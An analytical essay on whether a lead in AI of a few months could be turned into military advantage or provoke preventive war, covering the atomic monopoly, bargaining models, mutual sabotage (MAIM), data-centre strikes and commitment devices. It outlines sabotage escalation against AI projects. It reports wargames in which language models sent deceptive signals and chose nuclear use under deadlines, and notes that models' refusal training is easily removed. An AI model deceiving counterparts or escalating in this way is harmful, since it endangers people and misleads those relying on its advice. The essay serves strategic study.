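Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society only as fast as people adopt it, even if invention moves faster. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would include much military work.

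The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rose by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, which required many ordinary engineers, and that being first to invent the technology mattered less. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of six months will have little effect on the balance of power.

People who expect superintelligence reply that earlier technologies could not help with their own adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory, but a superhuman AI could write the software that connects it to old systems, train the staff and find a plan that needed fewer new parts. It might also notice a weakness that human planners had missed and the state could exploit with its existing equipment. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive depends on AI being able to do something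 like this.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Narayanan, Kapoor and Ding are persuasive about changes that involve a whole economy or army. But a secret operation might need only one agency and a few hundred people, so the average speed of adoption is weak evidence of how fast such an operation could use AI. The NSA was testing Mythos within months, even while the Air Force was trying to remove Anthropic's products.

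Superhuman planning would matter most if it removed slow steps altogether. Replacing a planned fleet of new drones with a cyberattack would save years, whereas a better schedule for building the drones might save only months. Nobody has shown that such shortcuts exist against a great power, and a government would have to trust a plan that its own experts didn't fully understand. The slow-adoption view therefore seems right about conquest for now, but it is much less reassuring about espionage and sabotage.

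### The atomic monopoly

The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. In early 1947 it probably had parts for about seven, none of them fully assembled. The official stockpile totals were 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. The early plutonium bombs were heavy, awkward and slow to assemble. A design suitable for mass production followed only after tests in the spring of 1948.

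In 1949, even senior US politicians didn't know how many atomic bombs their country had. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission, asked in a speech that year whether it had five, fifty or five hundred (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Such secrecy hides weakness from a rival, but it also makes it harder for a government to recognise and debate its own window of advantage.

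Military planners treated the bomb as a better way to fight a war like World War II. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a series of plans to bomb Soviet industry from bases in places such as Britain and Egypt. The 1949 Harmon Report estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might unite people behind their government.

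In 1948 the United States did not have enough bombs to drop one on each of those 70 cities. If conversion means being able to attack all of them, it took at least three years and left perhaps a year of the monopoly. If it means being able to defeat the Soviet Union by bombing alone, the United States had not managed it by the time of the Soviet test. It had the necessary invention from the start, but it also needed reactors, bombers, trained crews and a believable plan.

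The United States kept a practical advantage after its nuclear monopoly ended, because the Soviet Union also needed time to turn a tested bomb into a usable force. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union could reach American targets only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling weapons into ports. *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, examines how worry about this shrinking advantage shaped American policy between 1949 and 1954. In Trachtenberg's account, American leaders were cautious early in the Korean War because they felt unready for a general war, and became bolder as rearmament took effect.

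### Who wanted a preventive war, and why leaders refused

According to Gentile, Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued in a classified memo for a preventive war that relied heavily on nuclear weapons. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force removed him from the post. Both public appeals came a year after the Soviet test, when the American force was finally becoming large enough to fight such a war.

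The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, and would have been prepared to carry out the threat, to prevent a later war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He also hoped for a world government. Blackwell explains Russell's position in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, reviewing *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester's book on why the United States did not use its advantage. Quester thought a preventive war would have solved the problem of nuclear weapons only temporarily.

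A proposal to change the law also reached the White House. In December 1947 a board evaluating the Bikini Island atomic tests recommended broadening the definition of aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forwarded the report with the relevant paragraphs marked for President Truman. The proposal never became official policy, and Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

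Quester's main explanation is that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, also gives moral aversion as probably the most important reason. This support may not be independent, because the study came from the University of Maryland, where Quester taught. The study also cites the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, which made war seem less necessary.

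Moral aversion is hard to separate from military weakness before 1949, since a president with 13 bombs had good practical reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. American studies also predicted that the Soviet army would overrun much of Western Europe. But leaders still refused to attack in the early 1950s, when they had hundreds of bombs, which makes Quester's moral explanation more convincing for those years.

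This restraint might be weaker during an AI window. The aversion behind it was largely to killing the inhabitants of cities, and a cyberattack intended to disable missiles without killing anyone would not provoke it as strongly. A president might then be more willing to act, even if the attack could not be relied on to work that way.

### Do states usually take the chance?

In *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow compared cases in which one state had a military advantage over another, and argued that such an advantage is often not enough to make leaders attack. The American nuclear monopoly fits this view well.

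In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, lecture notes for MIT students, Van Evera takes the opposing view that bigger swings in relative power make war more likely. Declining states become more willing to fight and cut negotiations short. The examples include Germany against Russia in 1914 and Japan against the United States in 1941. But Van Evera also thinks windows are "common in perception, rare in reality", so leaders often fight because of an advantage they only imagine.

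Lebow and Van Evera disagree partly because they have different cases in mind. Lebow mostly examined states tempted by a favourable balance of power, whereas Van Evera is more concerned with states that fear decline. An AI leader whose window closes because its rival catches up would return to rough equality, which is much less frightening than the decline Germany expected before 1914. If the leader expected its rival to overtake it, Van Evera's examples would be more relevant.

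Germany had refused two earlier chances to attack. In 1875 General Moltke calculated that fighting a recovered France in 1877 would kill 100,000 more Germans than fighting immediately. In 1887 Moltke and General Waldersee called for an attack on Russia that winter, before German advantages in rifles and artillery disappeared. *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (Silverstone, 2016) shows that Chancellor Bismarck accepted the generals' estimates but refused both times because he thought even a victory would unite the rest of Europe against Germany. On Van Evera's reading, Germany used a third window under different leaders.

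The type of government may also matter. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), the political scientist Randall Schweller claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, while declining authoritarian powers had preferred it. But Van Evera's examples include Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Both targets were far weaker than a nuclear great power, which may explain why the two democracies were willing to attack them.

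In most of these cases leaders had years to think. Two months would leave much less time for persuasion, so an unprepared government would be even more likely to let the chance pass, though one that had already made its plans might act with much less debate than Bismarck and Truman faced.

### Reasons to hold back

Using a new technology can also shorten the lead, because it gives rivals something to mimic. *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology* (Blanken and Lepore, 2011) models states that can introduce a new military technology, mimic a rival's or drop out of the contest. In this model, a state that is far ahead should sometimes keep its best technology in reserve and release it only to beat a rival's next effort.

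The model refines an idea from the British admiral Jackie Fisher, who also championed HMS *Dreadnought*. That battleship, launched in 1906, shows the danger of moving first. It made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own much larger fleet, and Germany soon began building similar ships.

A cyberattack exposes the flaw it relies on. Suppose defenders need two months to stop an attack once it begins, the leader is ready in month 4, and the follower will catch up in month 9. The leader gets two months of use whether it attacks in month 4 or month 7. It can therefore wait until month 7 without shortening that period, provided that nobody finds the flaw in the meantime. Each month of delay after that loses a month of use, because the follower still catches up in month 9.

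Blanken and Lepore's advice therefore suits a leader with a long or secure lead better than one whose advantage will soon disappear. It applies most directly to AI models, because a company that releases its best model lets rivals distil it. A government that wanted to preserve a lead might ask companies to keep some models private while it prepared.

### What fits into a few months

**Theft of secrets** best suits a lead of months because it is valuable even when only some break-ins succeed. If AI agents tried 1,000 networks and entered 50, the leader could learn a great deal without having to coordinate anything. Intelligence agencies already have the staff and legal authority for it. Theft could also speed up other operations by revealing how good the rival's private models were, and so how long the leader had left.

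**Sabotage** fits within a lead of months if the attacker already has access and wants limited damage. A blackout as brief as Ukraine's would achieve little unless it supported another operation. Sabotaging the rival's AI programme might be more useful, since it could prolong the lead. If the follower was five months behind and lost three months of work, the lead would grow to eight months. Physical damage or a long blackout across a whole country would be much harder to cause.

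**Coercion** is less promising because the leader has to convince the rival that a threat is real without revealing how to defend against it. If the leader shut down one province's power as a demonstration, the rival would start looking for the flaw that made it possible. The rival could also drag out negotiations until the advantage disappeared. A leader might still win a small concession by setting a deadline of a few days, but a demand to give up nuclear weapons would be very hard to enforce. The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. American officials credited atomic diplomacy when the Soviets lifted the blockade the following year, but the Western airlift had also kept the city supplied.

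A lead of months is too short for **conquest**. The leader would have to neutralise the rival's nuclear weapons, defeat its remaining forces and then control its territory. Before the Gulf War, the American-led coalition spent more than five months just moving troops and existing equipment to the region. The leader could save time by moving its forces before its AI models were ready, but the rival would see the forces moving.

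## Why would a temporary edge make an attack more likely?

A lead of a few months is too short for conquest, but it could still cause a war. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive edge may attack first to avoid being at the rival's mercy. The leader may attack because it knows the edge will fade. War can break out even if neither side wants it, because neither can credibly promise how it will behave once the balance of power has changed.

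### Promises nobody can rely on

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war does so much damage to both sides. In principle, they could agree on roughly the division that a war would produce and avoid the destruction. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney imagines a country, Strongland, with an 80% chance of beating its rival, Weakville. Weakville could hand over about 80% of what was at stake, and both would be better off than if they fought.

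Such bargains can fail because each side knows more about its own strength than the other does and has reasons to bluff. They can also fail because of a commitment problem, in which the side that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain. A rising state may offer generous terms today, but nothing stops it from demanding more next year.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a large enough and rapid enough shift in power makes war unavoidable even when both sides know all the facts. In a simple version of the model, two states divide benefits worth 1 each year. They value next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, so everything they will ever divide is worth 10 today. A war gives the winner everything from then on, but destroys a fraction d of it. No bargain can prevent war if

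(1 − d) × p + 0.9 × (1 − d) × (1 − q) > 1

Here p is the declining state's chance of winning a war now, and q is its chance of winning one next year. The first term is the share the declining state can expect from fighting now. The second is the share the rising state can expect from fighting next year, discounted to today's value. If the two terms add up to more than the total available, no division can satisfy both states.

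Suppose the benefits at stake are worth 10 in total, a war would destroy 20% of them, and the follower has an even chance of winning now. Fighting now is worth 4 to the follower (0.5 × 0.8 × 10). If its chance will drop to 10% next year, the leader could then get 7.2 by fighting, which is worth 6.48 today at a 10% discount. Even if the leader gave up all of this year's benefits, the follower could get at most 3.52 from peace, so it attacks. A permanent even split would give each side 5, and the leader would gladly promise it, but the follower knows the leader would have no reason to keep that promise a year later.

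If the follower's chance drops only to 30%, it can get up to 4.96 from peace, and a bargain is possible. A bargain is also possible if its chance falls to 10% at ten percentage points a year. The speed of the shift matters because the leader can compensate the follower only with what it hands over before the shift is complete.

The amount a war would destroy matters at least as much. If the two sides start from even odds and a war would destroy more than about 29% of what they are dividing, no shift, however large, can meet the condition. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, so a preventive attack between nuclear powers makes sense only to a government that thinks it can escape retaliation or keep the fighting limited.

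### When the shift reverses

Now suppose that the follower's chance of winning falls from 50% to 10% for one year and then returns to 50%. If the leader can win a war within that year, the follower still does better by fighting now than by waiting for the year to pass. As before, peace is worth at most 3.52 to the follower, and fighting now is worth 4.

The reversal also gives the leader a reason to attack. War during the window is worth 7.2 to the leader, while peace is worth at most 6.4, because the follower could get 4 by fighting once the window closes, which is worth 3.6 a year earlier. If the edge were permanent, the leader could demand concessions every year, and the follower would rather grant them than fight. But because the edge is temporary, the follower can take its concessions back later and cannot credibly promise not to, so the commitment problem now affects each side in turn.

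Danger therefore arises three times:

- **Before the window opens**, the follower may strike while it still has an even chance.
- **While the window is open**, the leader is tempted by a war it would probably win. The follower may expect this and attack in desperation. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, Powell treats an advantage from striking first as another large, rapid shift in power, since a state that waits lets the advantage pass to its opponent.
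- **Before the window closes**, the leader must act or lose the chance. Even a leader that has held back for months may change its mind at this point.

All this assumes that the leader can finish a war before its edge disappears. Suppose instead that it can only bully the follower, taking all the benefits for one year before the balance returns. The value of the follower's half share then falls from 5 to 4.55. That is still better than the 4 it could get by fighting now, so it should wait.

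A real follower wouldn't know which case it was in. If it waits and the leader attacks during the window, the follower ends up with about 1.2, so waiting is better only if the follower puts the chance of such an attack below about one in six. That threshold would be higher if war destroyed more than 20%, but to relax, a follower must still believe both that it will catch up and that the leader's conversion time is longer than the window.

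### When would a preventive attack be likeliest?

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, with the same conclusions. In *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes its four variables:

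- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well a preventive attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The risk of an attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect "rapid changes and ...". If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states that are behind have time to catch up and less reason to fight.

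An AI lead can have lasting results even if it is brief, so its brevity alone should not reassure the follower. If the leader used a six-month lead to disarm its rival, the rival's later progress in AI would not bring back its missiles. The follower's fear depends on whether the results would last, and the evidence about conquest and nuclear forces suggests that a leader could not achieve lasting results in a few months.

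For the leader, the finding about monopolies is more worrying. A leader doesn't need to defend a monopoly that would last by itself. It has the strongest reason to attack when it expects to lose its edge by doing nothing but keep it by stopping the follower's programme. Limited sabotage would probably not make the edge last. If it delayed the follower by three months, the leader would face the same choice three months later, against a rival that now expected an attack.

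Burdette and Demelash recommend making attacks less effective by dispersing and hardening data centres and building spare ones. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to prioritise resilience and avoiding disaster over winning the race. Such protection would discourage attacks once finished, but while a state was still building it, a worried rival might see a last chance to strike.

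### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders act on what they expect, whether or not they are right. Even if AI could never make a disarming strike work, a government might attack because it feared its rival was about to manage one.

Experts' expectations differ enough to change whether a government would attack. Delaney puts the chance that the only country to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%. One reader who had studied the same problem put it below 10%, arguing that almost none of the proposed weapons would reliably undermine a second strike. In the example above, where the threshold was about one in six, a government acting on Delaney's estimate would attack, while one acting on the reader's would wait. Another reader expected rivals to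 see mostly a harmless commercial product, whose military uses would arrive slowly and almost unnoticed.

Governments may not have long to choose between these views. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed what would happen if China reached AGI before an American company. They wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether this gave China a durable advantage. Nobody has a test for this, and governments still struggle to find out how good each other's unreleased models are.

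Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but it could also convince them that they must not let a rival develop it first. Keeping quiet is also risky, because a government that learns late has less time to think. It seems better to tell leaders about the obstacles to using an AI lead as well as about the lead itself, since leaders who hear only that superintelligence will be decisive know only the argument for attacking.

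### Is uncertainty or speed the greater danger?

Kreps argues that the main danger comes before AGI arrives, in a long ambiguous period when states cannot tell what their rivals can or intend to do. Faster and more transparent development might therefore be safer, because governments would reach a shared understanding of the risks sooner. Kreps also expects AGI to reduce misunderstandings by improving prediction.

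In the same collection, Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, replies that speed itself is the danger. Competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Brundage forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable work that people do on computers. A state that thought its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent might feel an "imperative to strike first".

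They disagree partly about how much more dangerous each month of a fast race would be. Suppose a slow race lasts five years and carries a 1% chance of a disastrous miscalculation each month. The total risk is 45%. A one-year race with the same monthly risk has a total risk of 11%, which supports Kreps. But if the rush raises the monthly risk to 5%, the total is 46%, about the same as in the slow race.

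Powell's condition supports Brundage's view, because a rapid shift leaves less time to compensate the weaker side. Kreps is right that uncertainty can also cause wars, but Kreps's remedy requires transparency as well as speed, and both sides in a close race have reasons to keep secrets. American companies already keep their strongest models private. Greater openness could also make an attack more likely if it showed the follower that it was even further behind than it had feared.

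### Does racing defeat itself?

Expecting a window also makes states race to open one. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets the larger benefit, but the other still gains something by adopting it. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

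An invented example shows the difference. The first country to develop AGI gets a payoff of 10 and the other gets 4. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, its chance of being first rises to 80%. If the winner accelerated, both payoffs fall because its AGI is riskier. The payoffs below are averages.

| Choices | Riskier AGI costs each country 2 | Riskier AGI costs each country 3 |
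|---|---|---|
| Both choose the baseline | 7 each | 7 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7.2 for that country, 3.6 for the other | 6.4 for that country, 2.8 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 4 each |

When the cost is 2, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of 7. When the cost is 3, a country accelerates only if it expects the other to, so both can stay at 7 if each trusts the other to hold back.

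Being first would be less valuable if nobody could use the brief edge it brought. If the prize fell from 10 to 6, a country would no longer gain by accelerating alone, even at the lower cost, since it would get 4 rather than 5. The RAND model may also exaggerate the pressure to race by treating AGI as a discontinuous change with a single winner. With smooth progress, the second country might have comparable AI a few months later. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

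In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the real situation is already a trust dilemma, like the example with a cost of 3. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, which are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. On those assumptions, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hackers, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons.

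According to Katzke and Futerman, a state could avoid this danger only if it could keep a huge project secret, or if its rivals either did not understand what superintelligence meant or thought they could win the race themselves. Even a state that avoided war would have to keep control of a system strong enough to defeat great powers. If it did, whoever ran that system would have enough power to end democracy at home.

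This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because the winner will dominate, since that belief also gives the loser a reason to attack. It is less persuasive against pursuing an ordinary technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman accept the United States can do without racing to superintelligence. They expect rivals to be able to distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI because the two would look very different. But so far the strongest hacking abilities have come from general-purpose models that companies also sell for office work, so a rival might have trouble telling a commercial project from a bid for dominance.

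### Crises between AI models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and its opponent was not told that this was unintended.

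Deadlines greatly changed the results. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with deadlines. Payne describes one model that seemed passive when it had time but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. No model ever chose to give way, although some reduced the level of violence.

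In every game about a transition of power, the models reasoned about closing windows. The scenario text had introduced the idea, so this is little evidence about whether they would think of windows unprompted. The games are also better evidence about AI advisers than about human leaders. In an earlier experiment cited by Payne, about a crisis between the United States and China, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. A government that asked such a model about a fading advantage might get a more warlike answer because it mentioned that the advantage was about to end.

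### Strikes on data centres

Some analysts already discuss what the United States should do if it became the follower. One example is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes divides the race between the United States and China into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. The report recommends an exercise in which American officials would work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI programme.

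The options include sabotage by agents or hackers, which Stokes thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and air strikes. "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", Stokes writes, as quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

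Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for striking early. Stokes says that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might sometimes fail. If so, the United States would have some time to respond after China reached AGI. Stokes also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI, which could close the window with much less risk of war.

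Even planning for strikes can affect the rival's expectations. In *“鲁莽至极”* (“Utterly reckless”, 2026), the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy but said that openly discussing such attacks poisons the atmosphere. It also quoted an American critic, William Hartung, who warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. If Chinese leaders took the threat seriously, they would have good reason to hide how close they were to AGI. American leaders would then know even less about how much time they had when deciding whether to strike.

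## Can threats or promises stop a window from being used?

Analysts have proposed three ways to keep a temporary lead from ending in war. Rivals could threaten to sabotage any project that seeks dominance through AI, the leader could bind itself not to use its advantage, or each side could make itself so hard to attack that a brief lead achieves little. When a lead lasts only a few months, sabotage is the fastest option, but also the most dangerous if a government misjudges the timing. Resilience is the safest, but much of it takes years to build.

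### How mutual sabotage would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the threat of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can strike back after being attacked. They expect rivals to sabotage a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, and they hope this prospect will stop states from trying.

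A rival would start by spying on the project. If it saw a bid for dominance, it might secretly corrupt a training run, then openly hack the data centres, then bomb them or the power plants that supply them. The last step is wider war. The leader can take each step as a warning that a harsher one may follow.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that MAIM works by pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They want it to hold for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify. They also argue that AI projects are easy to damage, because data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

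### Would sabotage buy enough time?

Against a lead of months, sabotage has to meet two conditions:

time to notice + time to attack < time from the warning sign to a decisive edge

delay from each attack > time to prepare the next attack

Hendrycks and Khoja's warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that a recursion might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time. But if progress accelerated during that time, a slow rival might face a much stronger opponent than the one it had planned to stop.

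For the second condition, suppose the leader has 12 months of work left and the follower needs four months to prepare each attack. If each attack halts the project for three months, the leader gets one month of work done before the next attack and finishes in month 36. If each attack halts it for five months, the next one is ready before work resumes, and the project never finishes. But the leader will repair the flaw behind each attack, so later attacks should take longer to prepare. If preparation takes four months the first time, six the second, eight the third and so on, the leader finishes in month 27 even if each attack halts the project for five months.

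A follower five months behind need only halt the leader for five months to draw level. It might then pull ahead, giving its rival the same reason to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this as an advantage over racing, because each side slows the other down. But the leader can also use sabotage to extend its lead, and from the outside no one could tell whether an attack was meant to preserve a balance or destroy it.

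### The case against MAIM

Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also argued that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack.

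The point about hundreds of targets matters less when the lead is short, because the follower only has to delay the leader's best project, not destroy a whole industry. It still matters somewhat, since several American companies are close to the frontier and the follower might have to halt all of them.

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that gave in would lose its AI programme anyway. Suppose winning the race is worth 10, losing the programme is worth 0, and sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten. Racing is then worth 1 on average, which is more than the 0 from giving in, so the state races. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals should aim their threats at especially risky research, such as a recursion, to push the state towards safer methods. If those methods are worth 3, the state will switch. This is a good answer, but it works only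 if the state knows which research its rivals will tolerate.

The most serious objection is about false alarms. Rehman and colleagues expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Suppose there is a 5% chance that the leader has begun a recursion, and that the follower's spies would detect a real one 90% of the time but would also raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. If they raised the alarm, there would be only a 32% chance that they were right.

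False reports can bring a military close to using force. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The analyst's report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. A ship is much easier to check than a research project inside a company.

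Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM, and that states without an agreed escalation ladder would be even more likely to attack early. They are right that poor intelligence would frighten a follower under any strategy. But a follower that has already prepared its attacks can act on a false alarm much sooner than one that hasn't.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments would carry out the threat. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to risk war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think leaders would be more willing to act if a rival's AI was plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. If so, the threat would be least believable early on, when sabotage has the best chance of working.

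### Does gradual progress offer a point at which to act?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line: a nuclear attack. Mazarr doubts that AI will have one. In this view, superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and arrive in some fields long before others, so there will be no single moment when a rival has to act or lose.

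Fully autonomous AI research is a poor red line because a state could stay just short of it and still speed up its research enormously. A red line at AI doing half the research work would be reached sooner, but nobody outside a company could tell when the company had crossed it. Even Anthropic has only a rough estimate of how much of its own research Claude leads.

AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. A limit on computing power is an example. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Data centres are visible, and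 their operators could keep tamper-evident records. But if algorithms became 16 times as efficient, a company could train the same model with a sixteenth of the computation, without having to declare it.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line can deter even if it is vague. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the victim of a blackout knows that it has happened, whereas a follower may not notice that its rival has automated its research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses this difficulty.

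Gradual progress makes a follower more suspicious over a long period without giving it a clear point at which to act. That suspicion might be enough to justify spying, or sabotaging a single training run, since a mistake would do limited harm, but it isn't enough to justify an air strike.

### Can a leader bind itself?

Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made doing so easy. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is hopeless, and say that Russia would not be reassured by American promises.

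In Patell and Guest's model, the follower has to decide whether to attack before the leader gains its edge. An attack costs the follower c. If it waits and the leader then uses its edge, the follower loses a larger amount, V. It should attack if

chance that the leader gains and uses a decisive edge × V > c

If c is 20 and V is 100, the follower attacks when it puts that chance above 20%. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that such an edge is possible, an 80% chance that the leader will get it if so, and a 60% chance that the leader would then use it. The combined chance is 24%, so the follower attacks. If it believes American promises only enough to lower the 60% to 45%, the combined chance falls to 18% and it waits.

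The leader can make a promise more believable by arranging to lose something if it breaks the promise. A public pledge does this a little, because breaking it would damage the leader's reputation. Losses that the leader takes whether or not it keeps its word don't help, since an aggressive leader would gladly accept them to avoid an early attack. A deposit that the leader gets back only if it keeps its word may work better.

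In the model, a penalty for breaking the promise restrains an aggressive leader only if it is at least as large as the leader's gain from domination. Patell and Guest describe two reasons this is difficult. The power-shift problem is that a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The type-shift problem is that the leader's intentions may change, either because a new president takes office or because power changes the current one.

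A short window makes both problems smaller. Patell and Guest note that if the follower expects to catch up, the promise only has to hold until then. American presidents serve four-year terms, so a six-month window has about a one-in-eight chance of including an inauguration. A leader that could dominate for only six months also has less to gain, so a smaller penalty might be enough to deter it, unless it could do something irreversible in that time, such as disarming its rival.

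The deposit could be some of the United States' AI chips, which it would keep in a country it had little control over and use remotely. If the United States broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them. If the deposit were money, the United States might get it back a fixed time after its AI reached an agreed level. If the follower was six months behind, a year would probably be long enough. But the two sides would have to agree on when the AI had reached that level, which is as hard as agreeing on a red line for sabotage.

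The strongest promises, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make domination very difficult or impossible. For instance, American AI might lack the necessary skills or reliably refuse to help. A related idea is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. A simpler version would check its location and disable itself over the rival's territory.

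A rival would find such guarantees very hard to check. It would need to know that every powerful American model was harmless and that there were no others in secret data centres. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse harmful requests, and a harmless model might still help to build a dangerous successor. Special chips that limit what AI can do might take several years to develop, and a window of a few months would have closed by then.

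If Congress agreed, it could change the law sooner, perhaps by requiring the president to consult it before using AI for a first strike. But a 2014 bill, which never passed, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A law with the same limits might not cover a quick cyberattack by AI agents. New rules for secret AI weapons could also backfire by leading rivals to think that such weapons were close.

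### Making a brief edge survivable

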